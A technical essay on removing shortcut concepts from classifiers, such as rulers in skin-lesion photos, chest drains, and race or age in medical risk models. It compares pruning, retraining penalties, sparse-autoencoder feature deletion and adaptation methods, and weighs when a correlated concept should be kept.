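The two-axis skin classifier shows why a weight may not correspond to one concept. It adds the border and ruler values and reports melanoma when the sum is 1 or more. Suppose an engineer builds a bottleneck with the correct border direction, (1, 0), but a tilted ruler direction, (0.6, 0.8). The ruler score is then 0.6 × border + 0.8 × ruler. To reproduce the original classifier, training must give the ruler score a weight of 1.25 and the border score a weight of only 0.25, because three quarters of the border's influence comes through the ruler score.

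Deleting the ruler score leaves 0.25 × border. The melanoma without a ruler, at (2, 0), now scores 0.5, and the classifier misses it. But the border score is intact, so refitting the weights can correct the error. After P-ClArC deleted the same direction from the activations, no new head could separate the border from the ruler.

A quicker repair is to renormalise the weights, which means scaling up the remaining ones until they add up to the original total. The table shows the effect of this, and of the opposite mistake, where the ruler direction is correct but the border direction is (0.8, 0.6):

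| Mistake | Before | "Ruler" deleted | Deleted and renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler score includes some border | border + ruler | 0.25 × border | 1.5 × border |
| Border score includes some ruler | border + ruler | border + 0.75 × ruler | 1.2 × border + 0.9 × ruler |

In the first row, renormalising restores detection of the missed melanoma but gives the border too much weight, so a harmless lesion with a border value of 0.7 becomes a false alarm. In the second row, most of the shortcut is still in the score labelled "border", and renormalising strengthens it again. Refitting doesn't help in that case because the only remaining score mixes the two concepts.

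### Does a score measure what its name says?

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, trained a network to predict 112 attributes of birds, then cut the bill out of a test photograph. The network still gave high scores to the bill's colour, length and shape. Two of these scores stayed high even after the researchers removed the whole head.

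Some correlation between scores is legitimate because the concepts themselves are correlated, as with baldness and beards, an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025). It becomes a problem when the scores are more strongly correlated than the true concepts, for instance because the network predicts a beard from the absence of hair. Training may encourage this. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) points out that a model that knows how colour and number are related can predict the number from the colour, so its accuracy should improve as the correlation grows.

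To measure the effect, Heidemann and colleagues generated images containing two to four of six 3D shapes. In each training set, two of the shapes either both appeared or were both missing. The test images had no such correlation. These are the accuracies for detecting each shape, in per cent:

| Pair in training | First shape | Second shape |
|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5 | 43.1 |
| Cone and cube | 99.8 | 45.1 |
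| Sphere and cube | 78.4 | 66.1 |

In the first two rows, the network apparently learned one shape and used it to predict the other. Deleting "icosphere" from such a model would remove a second torus detector. Accuracy on a third shape could also suffer. When cones and cubes always occurred together, accuracy on cylinders was only 80.7%, although cylinders weren't correlated with either.

If rulers always appeared with large lesions in a training set, the "diameter" score might actually detect rulers, and deleting "ruler" would leave the shortcut in the "diameter" score. Or the "ruler" score might measure diameter, and deleting it would remove legitimate signal.

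However, a perfect correlation is an extreme case. With all the training data, accuracy on the icosphere fell only at correlations of about 0.9 or higher. It fell at lower correlations when there was less data, so small medical datasets are at greater risk. Heidemann and colleagues also studied only how well models predict concepts, not how deleting a mislabelled score would affect a final diagnosis.

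Comparing test accuracies is an easy way to check whether a network uses one concept to detect another. The comparison measures how accurately the network detects each concept on images where both are present or both are absent, and on images with only one of them. A large gap suggests that the network relies on one concept to detect the other. On the bird photographs, the gap was largest for the most strongly correlated pairs. The test would be unreliable on a skin archive with few small lesions beside rulers, because it depends on images that show one concept without the other.

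### Pruning a concept

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested deletion in ten scenarios, each with five kinds of object to recognise. In training, one kind always appeared with a particular companion, for example beds with dogs. In testing, it appeared with a different one, such as a cat. The researchers set the weight of "dog" to zero for the class "bed", which they call pruning, and also tried pruning followed by renormalisation. For comparison, they fine-tuned the model on images from the test conditions. The table shows average accuracy in per cent:

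| Model | Unedited | Pruned | Pruned and renormalised | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 65.6 | 68.6 | 75.0 | 85.9 |
| Hybrid | 65.7 | 67.2 | 71.3 | 86.1 |

Pruning alone raised the bottleneck's accuracy in five scenarios, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in three. The drops were small, probably one or two photographs each. After renormalisation, accuracy was no lower than the original in any scenario. This fits the worked example, in which the remaining weights were too small because the model had learned them with the deleted concept present.

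The accuracies appear to cover only the class with the misleading companion. Renormalising raises that class's weights, so the model may also have started to predict "bed" for images without one. Ruling this out would require the accuracy on the other four classes. Fine-tuning isn't a fair comparison because it uses images that an engineer usually doesn't have. Refitting the remaining weights on the original training images would have been fairer.

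A second experiment, with 30 volunteers who worked in machine learning, does include overall accuracy. In each of nine scenarios, the volunteers saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to delete. They deleted 3.65 concepts on average, in about 34 seconds, without seeing the model's accuracy.

Deleting the concepts the volunteers chose raised the bottleneck's accuracy on the affected class from 62.0% to 71.9%. Deleting the same number at random from the ten lowered it to 60.4%. The gain therefore came from choosing the right concepts, and deleting useful ones lowers accuracy.

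In the scenario where keyboards had always appeared with cats, the hybrid model's accuracy on keyboards rose from 52.0% to 78.8%, and its overall accuracy rose from 76.4% to 81.1%. With equal numbers of test images in each class, accuracy on the other four classes must have fallen only slightly, from about 82.5% to 81.7%. Volunteers recognised these concepts easily, though. Anyone can see that a cat isn't part of a keyboard, but deciding whether the skin around a lesion is evidence takes medical knowledge.

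### Penalising a concept during retraining

In *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2023) retrain the part of the model that turns concept scores into a diagnosis. They add a penalty on how strongly the diagnosis responds to a score a person has marked as irrelevant. This is the Right for the Right Reasons penalty, applied to concepts instead of pixels. Training can then adjust the other weights while reducing the shortcut's influence.

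They tested it on ConfDerm, a collection of 3,576 skin photographs in five subsets. In each subset's training data, every image of one class contains an artifact, such as the dark corners that some cameras leave. The test data don't have this correlation. The bottleneck has 12 clinical concepts and five artifacts. The table shows accuracy over both classes, in per cent, averaged over five runs:

| Artifact and its class in training | Original network | With concept scores | With scores and penalty |
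|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners, melanoma | 60.9 | 59.4 | 83.2 |
| Dark borders, benign | 72.1 | 73.4 | 75.9 |
| Rulers, benign | 77.9 | 77.9 | 80.4 |
| Hairs, benign | 64.3 | 64.3 | 74.9 |
| Air pockets, melanoma | 60.6 | 60.4 | 62.2 |

Concept scores alone made little difference, so the penalty produced nearly all the improvement. The gain for rulers is too small to rely on, because the standard deviation between runs was more than 6 points. Rulers also accompany benign lesions here, not malignant ones as in the example clinic.

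The average accuracies do not show how each class changed. In the dark-corner test, accuracy on melanomas rose from 23.5% to 85.0%. The classes are balanced, so if these figures come from the same runs as the averages, accuracy on benign lesions fell from about 98% to 81%. Much of that fall probably comes from removing the shortcut, as intended. A network that treats dark corners as a sign of melanoma will call most photographs without them benign, so it gets nearly every benign lesion right and most melanomas wrong. The experiment has no reference network, so it is unclear how much of the fall was collateral damage.

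Yan and colleagues also tried pruning with renormalisation on the dark-corner images. With a linear classifier, accuracy was 57.2%, compared with 60.9% for the original network, and they report that the edit harmed performance on benign lesions, the class without the artifact. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had gained 9 points with the same edit, in tests where one of five classes was paired with a misleading concept. The lesion task has only two diagnoses, so any change to the melanoma score also changes how many lesions the model calls benign.

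The type of classifier mattered as much as the penalty. The penalised model reached 83.1% with a small two-layer network but only 47.1% with a linear classifier, so retraining may not repair every bottleneck.

The retraining in Enouen and Galhotra's method also changes the network that produces the scores. It uses the deleted concept's scores to weight the training images so that the concept no longer predicts the label. Each image's weight is the frequency its combination of concept and label would have if the two were independent, divided by the combination's actual frequency. In the example clinic, melanomas with rulers would get a weight of 0.4 and melanomas without rulers 1.6. The method then alters some of the images that fit the correlation, for instance by adding bamboo to a picture of a waterbird on water.

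This approach improved accuracy in the worst group by up to 26% on image datasets with known shortcuts, but an improvement in one group doesn't rule out collateral loss in another. The weights also depend on the deleted score being accurate. If the ruler score partly reflects the lesion's border, the weighting will also weaken the link between irregular borders and melanoma, and the retrained model will learn less from this legitimate sign.

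### Splitting activations into learned features

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of concepts. It learns to describe each activation vector as a sum of features:

a = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is the fixed direction of one feature, and each f is how active that feature is in the current input. The vector b is constant, and ε is the part the autoencoder does not reproduce. Training makes ε small but also penalises activity, so only a few features are active at once. A person then examines the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and decides what it represents.

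Deleting feature i subtracts fᵢvᵢ from the activations, which changes nothing if the feature is inactive. If the reflection feature responds only to reflections, a photograph without reflections stays intact, even when the directions of other concepts overlap with the feature's direction. In the example where reflections lie along (1, 0) and white patches along (1, 1), a photograph with both is at (2, 1). An autoencoder that has learned both directions can describe it as one reflection plus one patch. Deleting the reflection leaves only the patch, at (1, 1).

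But nothing in the training requires the features to match the engineer's concepts. A single feature might respond to every white spot, so deleting it would also remove legitimate signal. The autoencoder might also split rulers across several features, such as one for each manufacturer's scale, and deleting one would leave the others. Some of the shortcut can also remain in ε, which deleting a feature doesn't change.

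### Deleting 55 features from a profession classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested such deletions on biographies from Bias in Bios. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses. As in SAEBench's test of spurious correlation removal, all the professors in the training data were male and all the nurses were female.

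In a method they call SHIFT, the researchers estimated how much each autoencoder feature affected the classifier's predictions and found 67 important ones. They examined all 67 and judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including features that promoted words associated with women. They set those features to zero and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

In the table, "gender" is how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, where 50% means no relationship. All figures are percentages:

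| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group, profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Named concepts | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| 55 features deleted by human judgement | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features deleted using balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons deleted using balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Features deleted by human judgement, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
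| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Deleting the features raised profession accuracy by nearly 27 points, but it could still have damaged legitimate signal. The last row is a better standard for judging this, and the classifier scored 4.5 points below it before retraining.

The second row directly compares named concepts with learned features. The classifier in that row received only the similarity between each biography and a set of concept vectors. It was 5 points less accurate than the classifier with deleted features and still relied more on gender. Learned features were the safer choice for this task, but a better list of concepts might have narrowed the difference.

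Choosing features by human judgement also worked better in the worst group than choosing them automatically. The automatic method deleted the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender on balanced data. Some of those may also have helped to identify the profession, which a person reading the examples could notice. Human judgement didn't help with single neurons, because the researchers could interpret almost none of them.

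### Retraining with the deletion in place

SHIFT ends by fine-tuning the edited classifier on the original data. As long as the deleted features stay at zero, training can't use them to reduce errors and has to rely more on what remains. This recovered 4.6 points of average accuracy and 13 points of worst-group accuracy. The activations must therefore still have contained information about profession that the classifier had been using badly. Refitting the skin bottleneck's border weight would repair the same kind of loss.

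The training data still linked gender perfectly to profession, so the classifier could have relearned the shortcut from any gender information left in the other features or in ε. It apparently didn't, since the match with gender fell from 54.0% to 52.0%. An engineer could therefore use this method even when the data contain no counterexamples, such as X-rays that show a drain but no collapsed lung. The result might not hold when a surviving feature combines the shortcut with real evidence, because retraining could increase the weight of both.

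Marks and colleagues didn't run a control that deleted 55 of the 67 features at random. They measured only gender and profession, not whether the deletions damaged other information in the biographies. They also deleted the 55 features together, so the result doesn't show that any one of them was safe to delete alone. An engineer who wanted to delete a single "ruler" feature would need to check what else it encodes, for instance with the frozen probes that SAEBench uses, and then look for other features that still detect rulers.

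## When is it a mistake to remove the correlated concept at all?

Artifacts can carry real information, and in some cases the engineer should leave the concept alone. Every correction described so far assumes that the ruler, the background or the drain should go, which is the usual view. *ShortKit-ML*, a 2026 toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical images, contrasts "clinically meaningful signal" with rulers, chest drains and the left and right markers on X-rays.

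The case for keeping it has three premises:

- The concept adds information about the label, given everything else the model sees.
- The relation between concept and label will hold where the model is used.
- Using the concept does not defeat the purpose of the prediction.

If all three are true, removing the concept makes the model worse with no benefit. A correlation in the training data does not establish any of them. The concept may not even add information, because the other features may already contain whatever it indicates. But often they don't. Khani and Liang note that legitimate features can be so noisy or incomplete that even the best possible model needs the shortcut concept to reach its highest accuracy.

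### The ruler and the doctor's suspicion

In the example clinic, half of the melanoma photographs show a ruler, compared with one in seven of the benign ones, so a ruler multiplies the odds of melanoma by 3.5. The factor would be smaller among lesions that look alike, but probably still above one.

The relation is fragile, though. It would disappear if the clinic began to measure every lesion. Using the model could also change it, for instance if staff learn that a ruler raises the score and start adding one to get a patient seen sooner.

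Using the ruler as a signal can also defeat the model's purpose, because the ruler reflects a suspicion the doctor already has. Suppose a dermatologist examines a lesion, puts the chance of melanoma at 50% and measures it for that reason. The ruler then raises the model's score. If the dermatologist treats this increase as independent evidence, the odds of melanoma rise from 1:1 to 3.5:1, a probability of 78%, even though nobody has learned anything new about the lesion.

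The model may still help someone other than the referring doctor. A specialist at another hospital who has 200 referred photographs to review, and has met none of the patients, would benefit from first opening the ones that worried a colleague, and a ruler is useful evidence of that worry. But the referring doctor could state the suspicion on the form, which would be more precise. And a second reader is most valuable for melanomas that nobody suspected. Those tend to have no ruler beside them, so a model that uses rulers will give them lower scores.

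### The habitat and the chest drain

Habitat adds information when the animal is hard to see, and the link between a species and its habitat usually holds at new sites in similar country. But the network must still give habitat the right weight. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) describes a way to test this with real images that contain the suspect feature but not the object. If a network classifies a picture of empty reeds as a warbler, it is treating the background as sufficient evidence.

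Whether a bird classifier should use habitat as a cue depends on the user. Habitat helps a birdwatcher who wants a name for a blurred bird, but not an ecologist who wants to know whether a species is moving into new habitats. When a picture is unclear, the model will favour species usually found in that habitat, so it will miss some of the birds that have moved.

The chest drain adds a great deal of information, and its correlation with collapsed lungs may well hold in any hospital that treats them the same way. It fails the third premise in a warning system, because patients with an undiagnosed collapsed lung have no drain. A researcher counting past cases in an archive could legitimately use the drain as evidence, but it would not help a doctor check whether a treated lung has re-expanded, since all those patients have one.

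### Features that are necessary but not sufficient

In language tasks, some features that researchers call spurious help determine the correct answer. Suppose a model must judge whether "the lesion did not grow" contradicts "the lesion grew". The word "not" is a well-known shortcut, because people who write contradictions for training data tend to use it. But without "not", these two sentences no longer contradict each other.

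Joshi and colleagues use two probabilities from the theory of causation to describe the difference. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature, among examples that have both the feature and the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, among examples that have neither. They call a feature spurious to the extent that it isn't sufficient, and acknowledge that this definition may cover almost every feature in language.

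Spurious features are either irrelevant or necessary. A director's name in a film review is irrelevant, because changing it doesn't affect the reviewer's opinion. A negation word is necessary in many sentences but rarely sufficient, so a model should use it together with the words around it.

To estimate necessity, the researchers had a language model replace the feature and then labelled the new sentences themselves. They used only 20 examples, so the values are rough. The table also shows how easily a probe could extract each feature from RoBERTa-large, measured by compression, before and after the researchers balanced the training data:

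| Feature | Estimated necessity | Compression, original data | Compression, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation words | 0.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Shared words | 0.7 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Added punctuation | 0 | 47.6 | 10.2 |

Balancing removed the benefit of using each feature as a shortcut. The network then encoded the punctuation much less clearly, but it continued to encode the negation words and shared words, which the task required. So if a probe still detects a necessary feature after balancing, that doesn't mean the correction failed.

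The distinction is also relevant to the earlier INLP results. Removing shared words sharply lowered accuracy on the sentence pairs that went against the correlation, and lowered average accuracy by a smaller amount. Removing the punctuation did not sharply lower accuracy on those pairs. Removing negation words did less damage at first than removing shared words, but accuracy eventually dropped suddenly.

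Joshi and colleagues explain that a network combines a necessary feature with others, as "not" combines with "good", so deleting the feature also deletes the combination. Some of the damage could instead come from the number of deletions, since the main drop came after about 300 rounds of deletion on a representation with 1,024 dimensions. The punctuation result counts against this explanation, but a comparison with random deletions would have tested it more directly.

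Relevant and irrelevant features also require different tests. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something irrelevant and check that the prediction stays the same, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should reverse the label. Applying an invariance test to "not" would penalise a model for correctly changing its prediction when the word is removed.

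These definitions don't transfer directly to photographs. In a language task, the text determines the label, so changing a word can change the correct answer. Painting over a ruler in a photograph doesn't change whether the lesion is a melanoma. By Joshi's definition, the ruler's necessity is therefore zero, even if its marks are the only way to tell that the lesion is 7.5 millimetres wide. Low necessity is thus not enough to justify removing a feature, although high necessity is a strong reason to keep it.

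### When correlation and causal relevance disagree

Gardner and colleagues proposed that, in language tasks, any correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. In response, Eisenstein (2022) showed in *Informativeness and Invariance* that a feature can be informative without affecting the label, and can affect the label without being informative by itself.

In his example, restaurant reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, so 80% of pizza reviews are positive and 80% of sushi reviews are negative. The word "pizza" therefore helps predict whether a review is positive, even though replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in "the pizza was amazing" would not make the sentence negative.

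For the opposite case, suppose these four kinds of sentence are equally common:

| Sentence | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| The pizza is delicious | Positive |
| The pizza isn't disappointing | Positive |
| The pizza is disappointing | Negative |
| The pizza isn't delicious | Negative |

Half of the sentences with "isn't" are positive, and so are half of those with "delicious". Neither word predicts the sentiment alone, but together they determine it. Removing either word would reduce a model's predictions to chance, yet an engineer who checked only how each word correlates with sentiment would see no reason to keep either.

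The spacing of ruler marks can work the same way, since it is relevant to the diagnosis only when combined with the lesion's width in pixels.

Eisenstein recommends that engineers concentrate on features that correlate with the label but don't affect it, such as "pizza" in this example. He reasons that word frequencies tend to change between settings, while word meanings are more stable, so his argument depends on whether the correlation will hold. If the reviews will always come from the same pizza lovers, the word could still help a model interpret an ambiguous comment such as "the pizza was unreal". Nobody can tell from the data whether the reviewers will stay the same, and Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the subject.

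### Age in medical images

Age raises the same problem in medicine, because it is a real risk factor for many diseases and can also serve as a shortcut. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) therefore doesn't treat every use of age as a fault. It defines a shortcut as an effect of a patient attribute that makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance, though the user has to decide how much improvement is considerable.

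The test varied how strongly a network encoded age. A second head predicted age from the same activations used for the diagnosis, and training could reward the shared layers for helping this head or, with the sign reversed, penalise them for it. The researchers trained 125 networks on each dataset, with five random starts for each of 25 settings, and checked whether networks that encoded age more strongly were also less fair. Fairness here means that error rates do not rise or fall with age.

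The researchers applied the test to pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. In the original data, patients with an effusion were on average three years older than those without. Networks that encoded more information about age were slightly less fair, with a rank correlation of 0.22. When the researchers selected training images to widen the age gap to 11 years, the correlation rose to 0.67. When they removed the gap, the correlation was no longer significant.

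Networks could encode age equally well and still differ greatly in fairness. Among networks that could predict a patient's age to within about nine years, error rates changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of life in those trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on data with the 11-year age gap. Balancing the data made the networks fairer without reducing their overall performance or removing the age information. With the original data, making the network encode less information about age improved fairness slightly but reduced performance.

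The test can also find no shortcut. In the data for a skin model, patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, and the model was less sensitive to acne in older patients. Brown and colleagues found no significant link between age encoding and this unfairness. But the correlation was 0.18, close to the 0.22 they counted as a shortcut for effusion, so the two cases may differ less than these results suggest.

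The evidence for removing race was better when the task was detecting enlarged hearts. Networks that encoded race more strongly were less fair. Some of the fairer networks performed as well as the original, so race apparently added little that was needed for the task.

### Leaving race out of a cancer model

Whether a medical model should use race is more contested. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, studied 4,230 patients who had surgery for bowel cancer. They compared a model that left out race and ethnicity with one that included them and let their effect vary with cancer stage. Doctors could use such a model to decide who needs closer monitoring.

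This table shows the results if everyone with a predicted risk of at least 5% counts as high-risk. All figures are percentages:

| Group | Recurrence within three years | Recurrences missed, race omitted | Recurrences missed, race included | False alarms, race omitted | False alarms, race included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9.5 | 3.1 | 7.9 | 69.1 | 64.1 |
| Black | 13.8 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 65.0 | 74.9 |
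| Hispanic | 13.0 | 12.0 | 9.2 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 12.5 | 10.0 | 1.6 | 64.4 | 81.9 |

Khor and colleagues conclude that simply omitting race can make predictions worse for minority patients. The table supports this for missed recurrences, though the groups are small and the confidence intervals are wide. But including race raised the false alarm rate in every minority group. With race included, the gap between the best and worst groups narrowed from 8.9 to 7.6 points for missed recurrences but widened from 5.6 to 17.8 points for false alarms.

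Much of this looks like a shift in the scores. Adding race raised the predicted risk of minority patients and lowered that of White patients, much as separate thresholds for each group would have. The overall AUC stayed at 0.75. By a rough count, with race included, the model missed ten more recurrences among White patients and ten fewer among the others. Net benefit, which weighs detected recurrences against false alarms, fell overall from 65.4% to 64.6% of the maximum. It rose for Hispanic and Asian patients and fell for White and Black patients.

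Calibration is a better argument for including race. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too moderate, was 1.51 for Black patients without race in the model, so the model overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones. Including race brought the slope to 1.09. A doctor who discusses a patient's risk with them needs the estimate to be accurate, wherever the threshold is.

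*Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* similarly reports that calibration was best for every group when the model included race and ethnicity. With these variables, the model classified more of the Black and Hispanic women who later developed advanced cancer as being at raised risk, but fewer of the Asian and White women who did.

In other cases, race seems to add nothing. In *Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race*, the predictor selection procedure left race out. When the researchers included it anyway, Black patients had 1.08 times the odds of advanced bowel growths that White patients had, with a confidence interval of 0.75 to 1.54, which is too wide to rule out a useful effect. Separate models for the two groups shared only two predictors, so race could still change how other predictors relate to risk.

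*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* gives another reason to include race: medical records may be less complete for some groups. If doctors record family history less reliably for Black patients, an empty entry is weaker evidence of low risk for them than for White patients. A model can adjust for this only if its inputs include the patient's race or a direct measure of how complete the record is.

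### Why removal must cost something if nothing changes

The first two premises have a formal counterpart in fair representation learning, which trains a network so that its activations contain no information about an attribute such as race. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) call this training effective if it removes information about the attribute that ordinary training would have encoded. They call it harmless if, at deployment, the activations still contain as much information about the label as the full input does.

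Correcting training to remove a correlated attribute provably can't be both effective and harmless if the model is used on data from the same distribution as its training data. With unlimited data, ordinary training encodes the attribute only if it helps to predict the label once the other features are known. The correction therefore has an effect only if the attribute adds information in the training data, and it is harmless only if the attribute adds none in the data the model is used on. Both conditions can't hold when the two distributions are the same.

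The result is more general than Zhao and Gordon's bound, which depends on a difference in base rates, but it doesn't give the size of the loss, which could be negligible. It also describes an ideal network, and a real one may encode an attribute it doesn't need.

Jones and colleagues tested adversarial training with Learning Not to Learn on five medical datasets, with 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. When the training and test data came from the same source, the method never clearly improved accuracy for either group and sometimes reduced it.

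They then damaged the training data for one group and tested on undamaged data, so that the attribute was informative only in training, which should favour removal. They dropped patients to change how common the disease was in one version, corrupted the images in another, and corrupted the labels in a third. Adversarial training helped only with the corrupted images, and only if the network could easily tell the groups apart. When the groups were hard to tell apart, it substantially reduced accuracy for both groups. A relation that won't hold outside the training data is therefore a good reason to stop a model from using a concept, but a particular removal method may still do more harm than the shortcut.

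### The arguments for removing it anyway

An engineer can seldom be sure that the relation between an artifact and a disease will hold. A hospital may change its scanner or referral rules without telling anyone who maintains the model, and the model will keep producing confident scores. Khani and Liang's worst-case result supports removing the artifact in this situation, because removal protects patients if the artifact changes independently of the disease.

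A model that uses sex or skin colour may be more accurate on average but less accurate for a man with breast cancer or a patient with dark skin and melanoma. Brown and colleagues warn that a model can give too much weight to such an attribute and too little to direct clinical evidence. They call this stereotyping, and it can happen even when the attribute has a real biological link to the disease.

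The information that race adds to a model may reflect unequal care. Khor and colleagues attribute the differences in recurrence to structural racism and inequality. Whether a model should use such a difference depends partly on how doctors respond to a high score. If they schedule more check-ups, including race directs care to patients who need it. If they used a poor prognosis to withhold a costly treatment, including race would add to the harm that produced the difference.

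Unequal care can also affect the labels. Khor and colleagues identified recurrences from diagnosis codes and patterns of health care use, and they acknowledge that errors in this method could affect the measured bias by an unknown amount. If patients in one racial group have less access to a doctor, their recurrences may never be recorded, and a model could learn that belonging to that group lowers the risk. Race would then help the model predict the recorded label but make its predictions of the disease worse, so the premise that race adds information has to mean information about the disease.

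Some of the disagreement would remain even with perfect data. Khor and colleagues distinguish fairness in treatment, where patients with the same clinical features get the same care, from fairness in outcome, where a disadvantaged group gets more resources to reach equal health. Fairness in treatment favours leaving race out, while fairness in outcome favours including it if outcomes differ and no clinical measurement can replace it.

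### Supplying the legitimate part directly

The engineer can often remove the concept and supply its useful information another way. If the ruler is useful because it shows the lesion's size, a nurse can enter the diameter in millimetres, and the patient can report whether the lesion has grown. For wildlife pictures, the recorded location can replace the information in the background.

A separate entry has advantages over a cue in the picture. Doctors can see it, correct it or leave it blank, and an engineer can measure how much the model relies on it. Once the model receives the diameter directly, the ruler adds only information about the doctor's suspicion and perhaps the clinic's habits, so removing it is much easier to justify. After supplying the replacement, the engineer should check again whether the artifact adds information.

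The same approach can work for race. Khor and colleagues cite calculators for kidney function and urinary tract infection in which researchers replaced race with other factors without losing accuracy in any subgroup. Such a replacement requires knowing what race was standing in for and being able to measure it.

### Adapting the concept to each setting

If nobody can measure the legitimate part separately, the model can relearn what the concept means at each new site. With enough diagnosed photographs from the new clinic, an engineer could retrain the last layer. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proposes Stable Feature Boosting, which needs no diagnoses from the new site. It uses features whose relation to the diagnosis is the same at every site to learn how an unstable feature relates to the diagnosis at the new one.

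Suppose one classifier looks only at the lesion. Its provisional labels are right for 80% of melanomas and 90% of benign lesions. At a new clinic, it labels 38% of the photographs with rulers as melanoma, and 17% of those without. These shares include its mistakes, but the method can correct for them:

P(melanoma | ruler) = (0.38 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.40

The same calculation gives 0.10 for photographs without a ruler. These are the true rates in the example clinic, and the method has recovered them without a single diagnosis. It then combines the two sources of evidence:

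combined odds = odds from lesion × odds from ruler / overall odds

In this clinic, 16% of lesions are melanomas. If the probability of melanoma based on the lesion alone is 30%, a ruler raises it to 60% and its absence lowers it to 20%. At a clinic where rulers are equally common beside melanomas and benign lesions, the classifier would label about 21% of each group as melanoma. The corrected rates would both be 16%, and a ruler would not change the 30% probability.

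The method works even if the provisional labels are only slightly better than chance, but it then needs many more photographs. It also depends on two conditions that a skin clinic may not meet. First, lesions that look the same must have the same probability of melanoma everywhere, which would be false if one clinic sees only high-risk patients. Second, among lesions with the same diagnosis, the presence of a ruler must be unrelated to the lesion's appearance. But doctors measure the lesions that look worrying, so the combined odds would count some evidence twice.

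The best results come from artificial data. In ColorMNIST, a collection of coloured handwritten digits, the model must tell low digits from high ones. A digit's shape matches its label 75% of the time. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in training, but its relation to the label reverses in testing. Accuracy was 27.9% for an ordinary network, 69.7% for one trained to use only stable features, and 88.1% for Stable Feature Boosting. A network trained on labelled test data reached 89.9%.

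When adaptation isn't possible, the choice to keep or remove colour depends on how likely the relation is to hold. Suppose using colour gives about 90% accuracy if the relation holds and 28% if it reverses, while ignoring colour gives 70% either way. Keeping colour is the better choice only if the chance that the relation holds is above about 68%, because 0.68 × 90 + 0.32 × 28 is about 70. A weaker shortcut or a milder change would give a different threshold.

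The method also did well on a synthetic dataset in which the two kinds of feature remained related even among examples with the same label. It reached 88.6%, compared with 69.6% for the stable-feature method. The authors suggest that this violation of the method's assumption may have been mild, or that a weaker assumption is enough.

The gains were smaller on real images. For a model trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons, adaptation raised accuracy on sketches of objects from 69.7% to 71.8%. On Camelyon17, a medical dataset, all the methods performed about equally well after proper tuning, so it is unclear how much adaptation would help a hospital.
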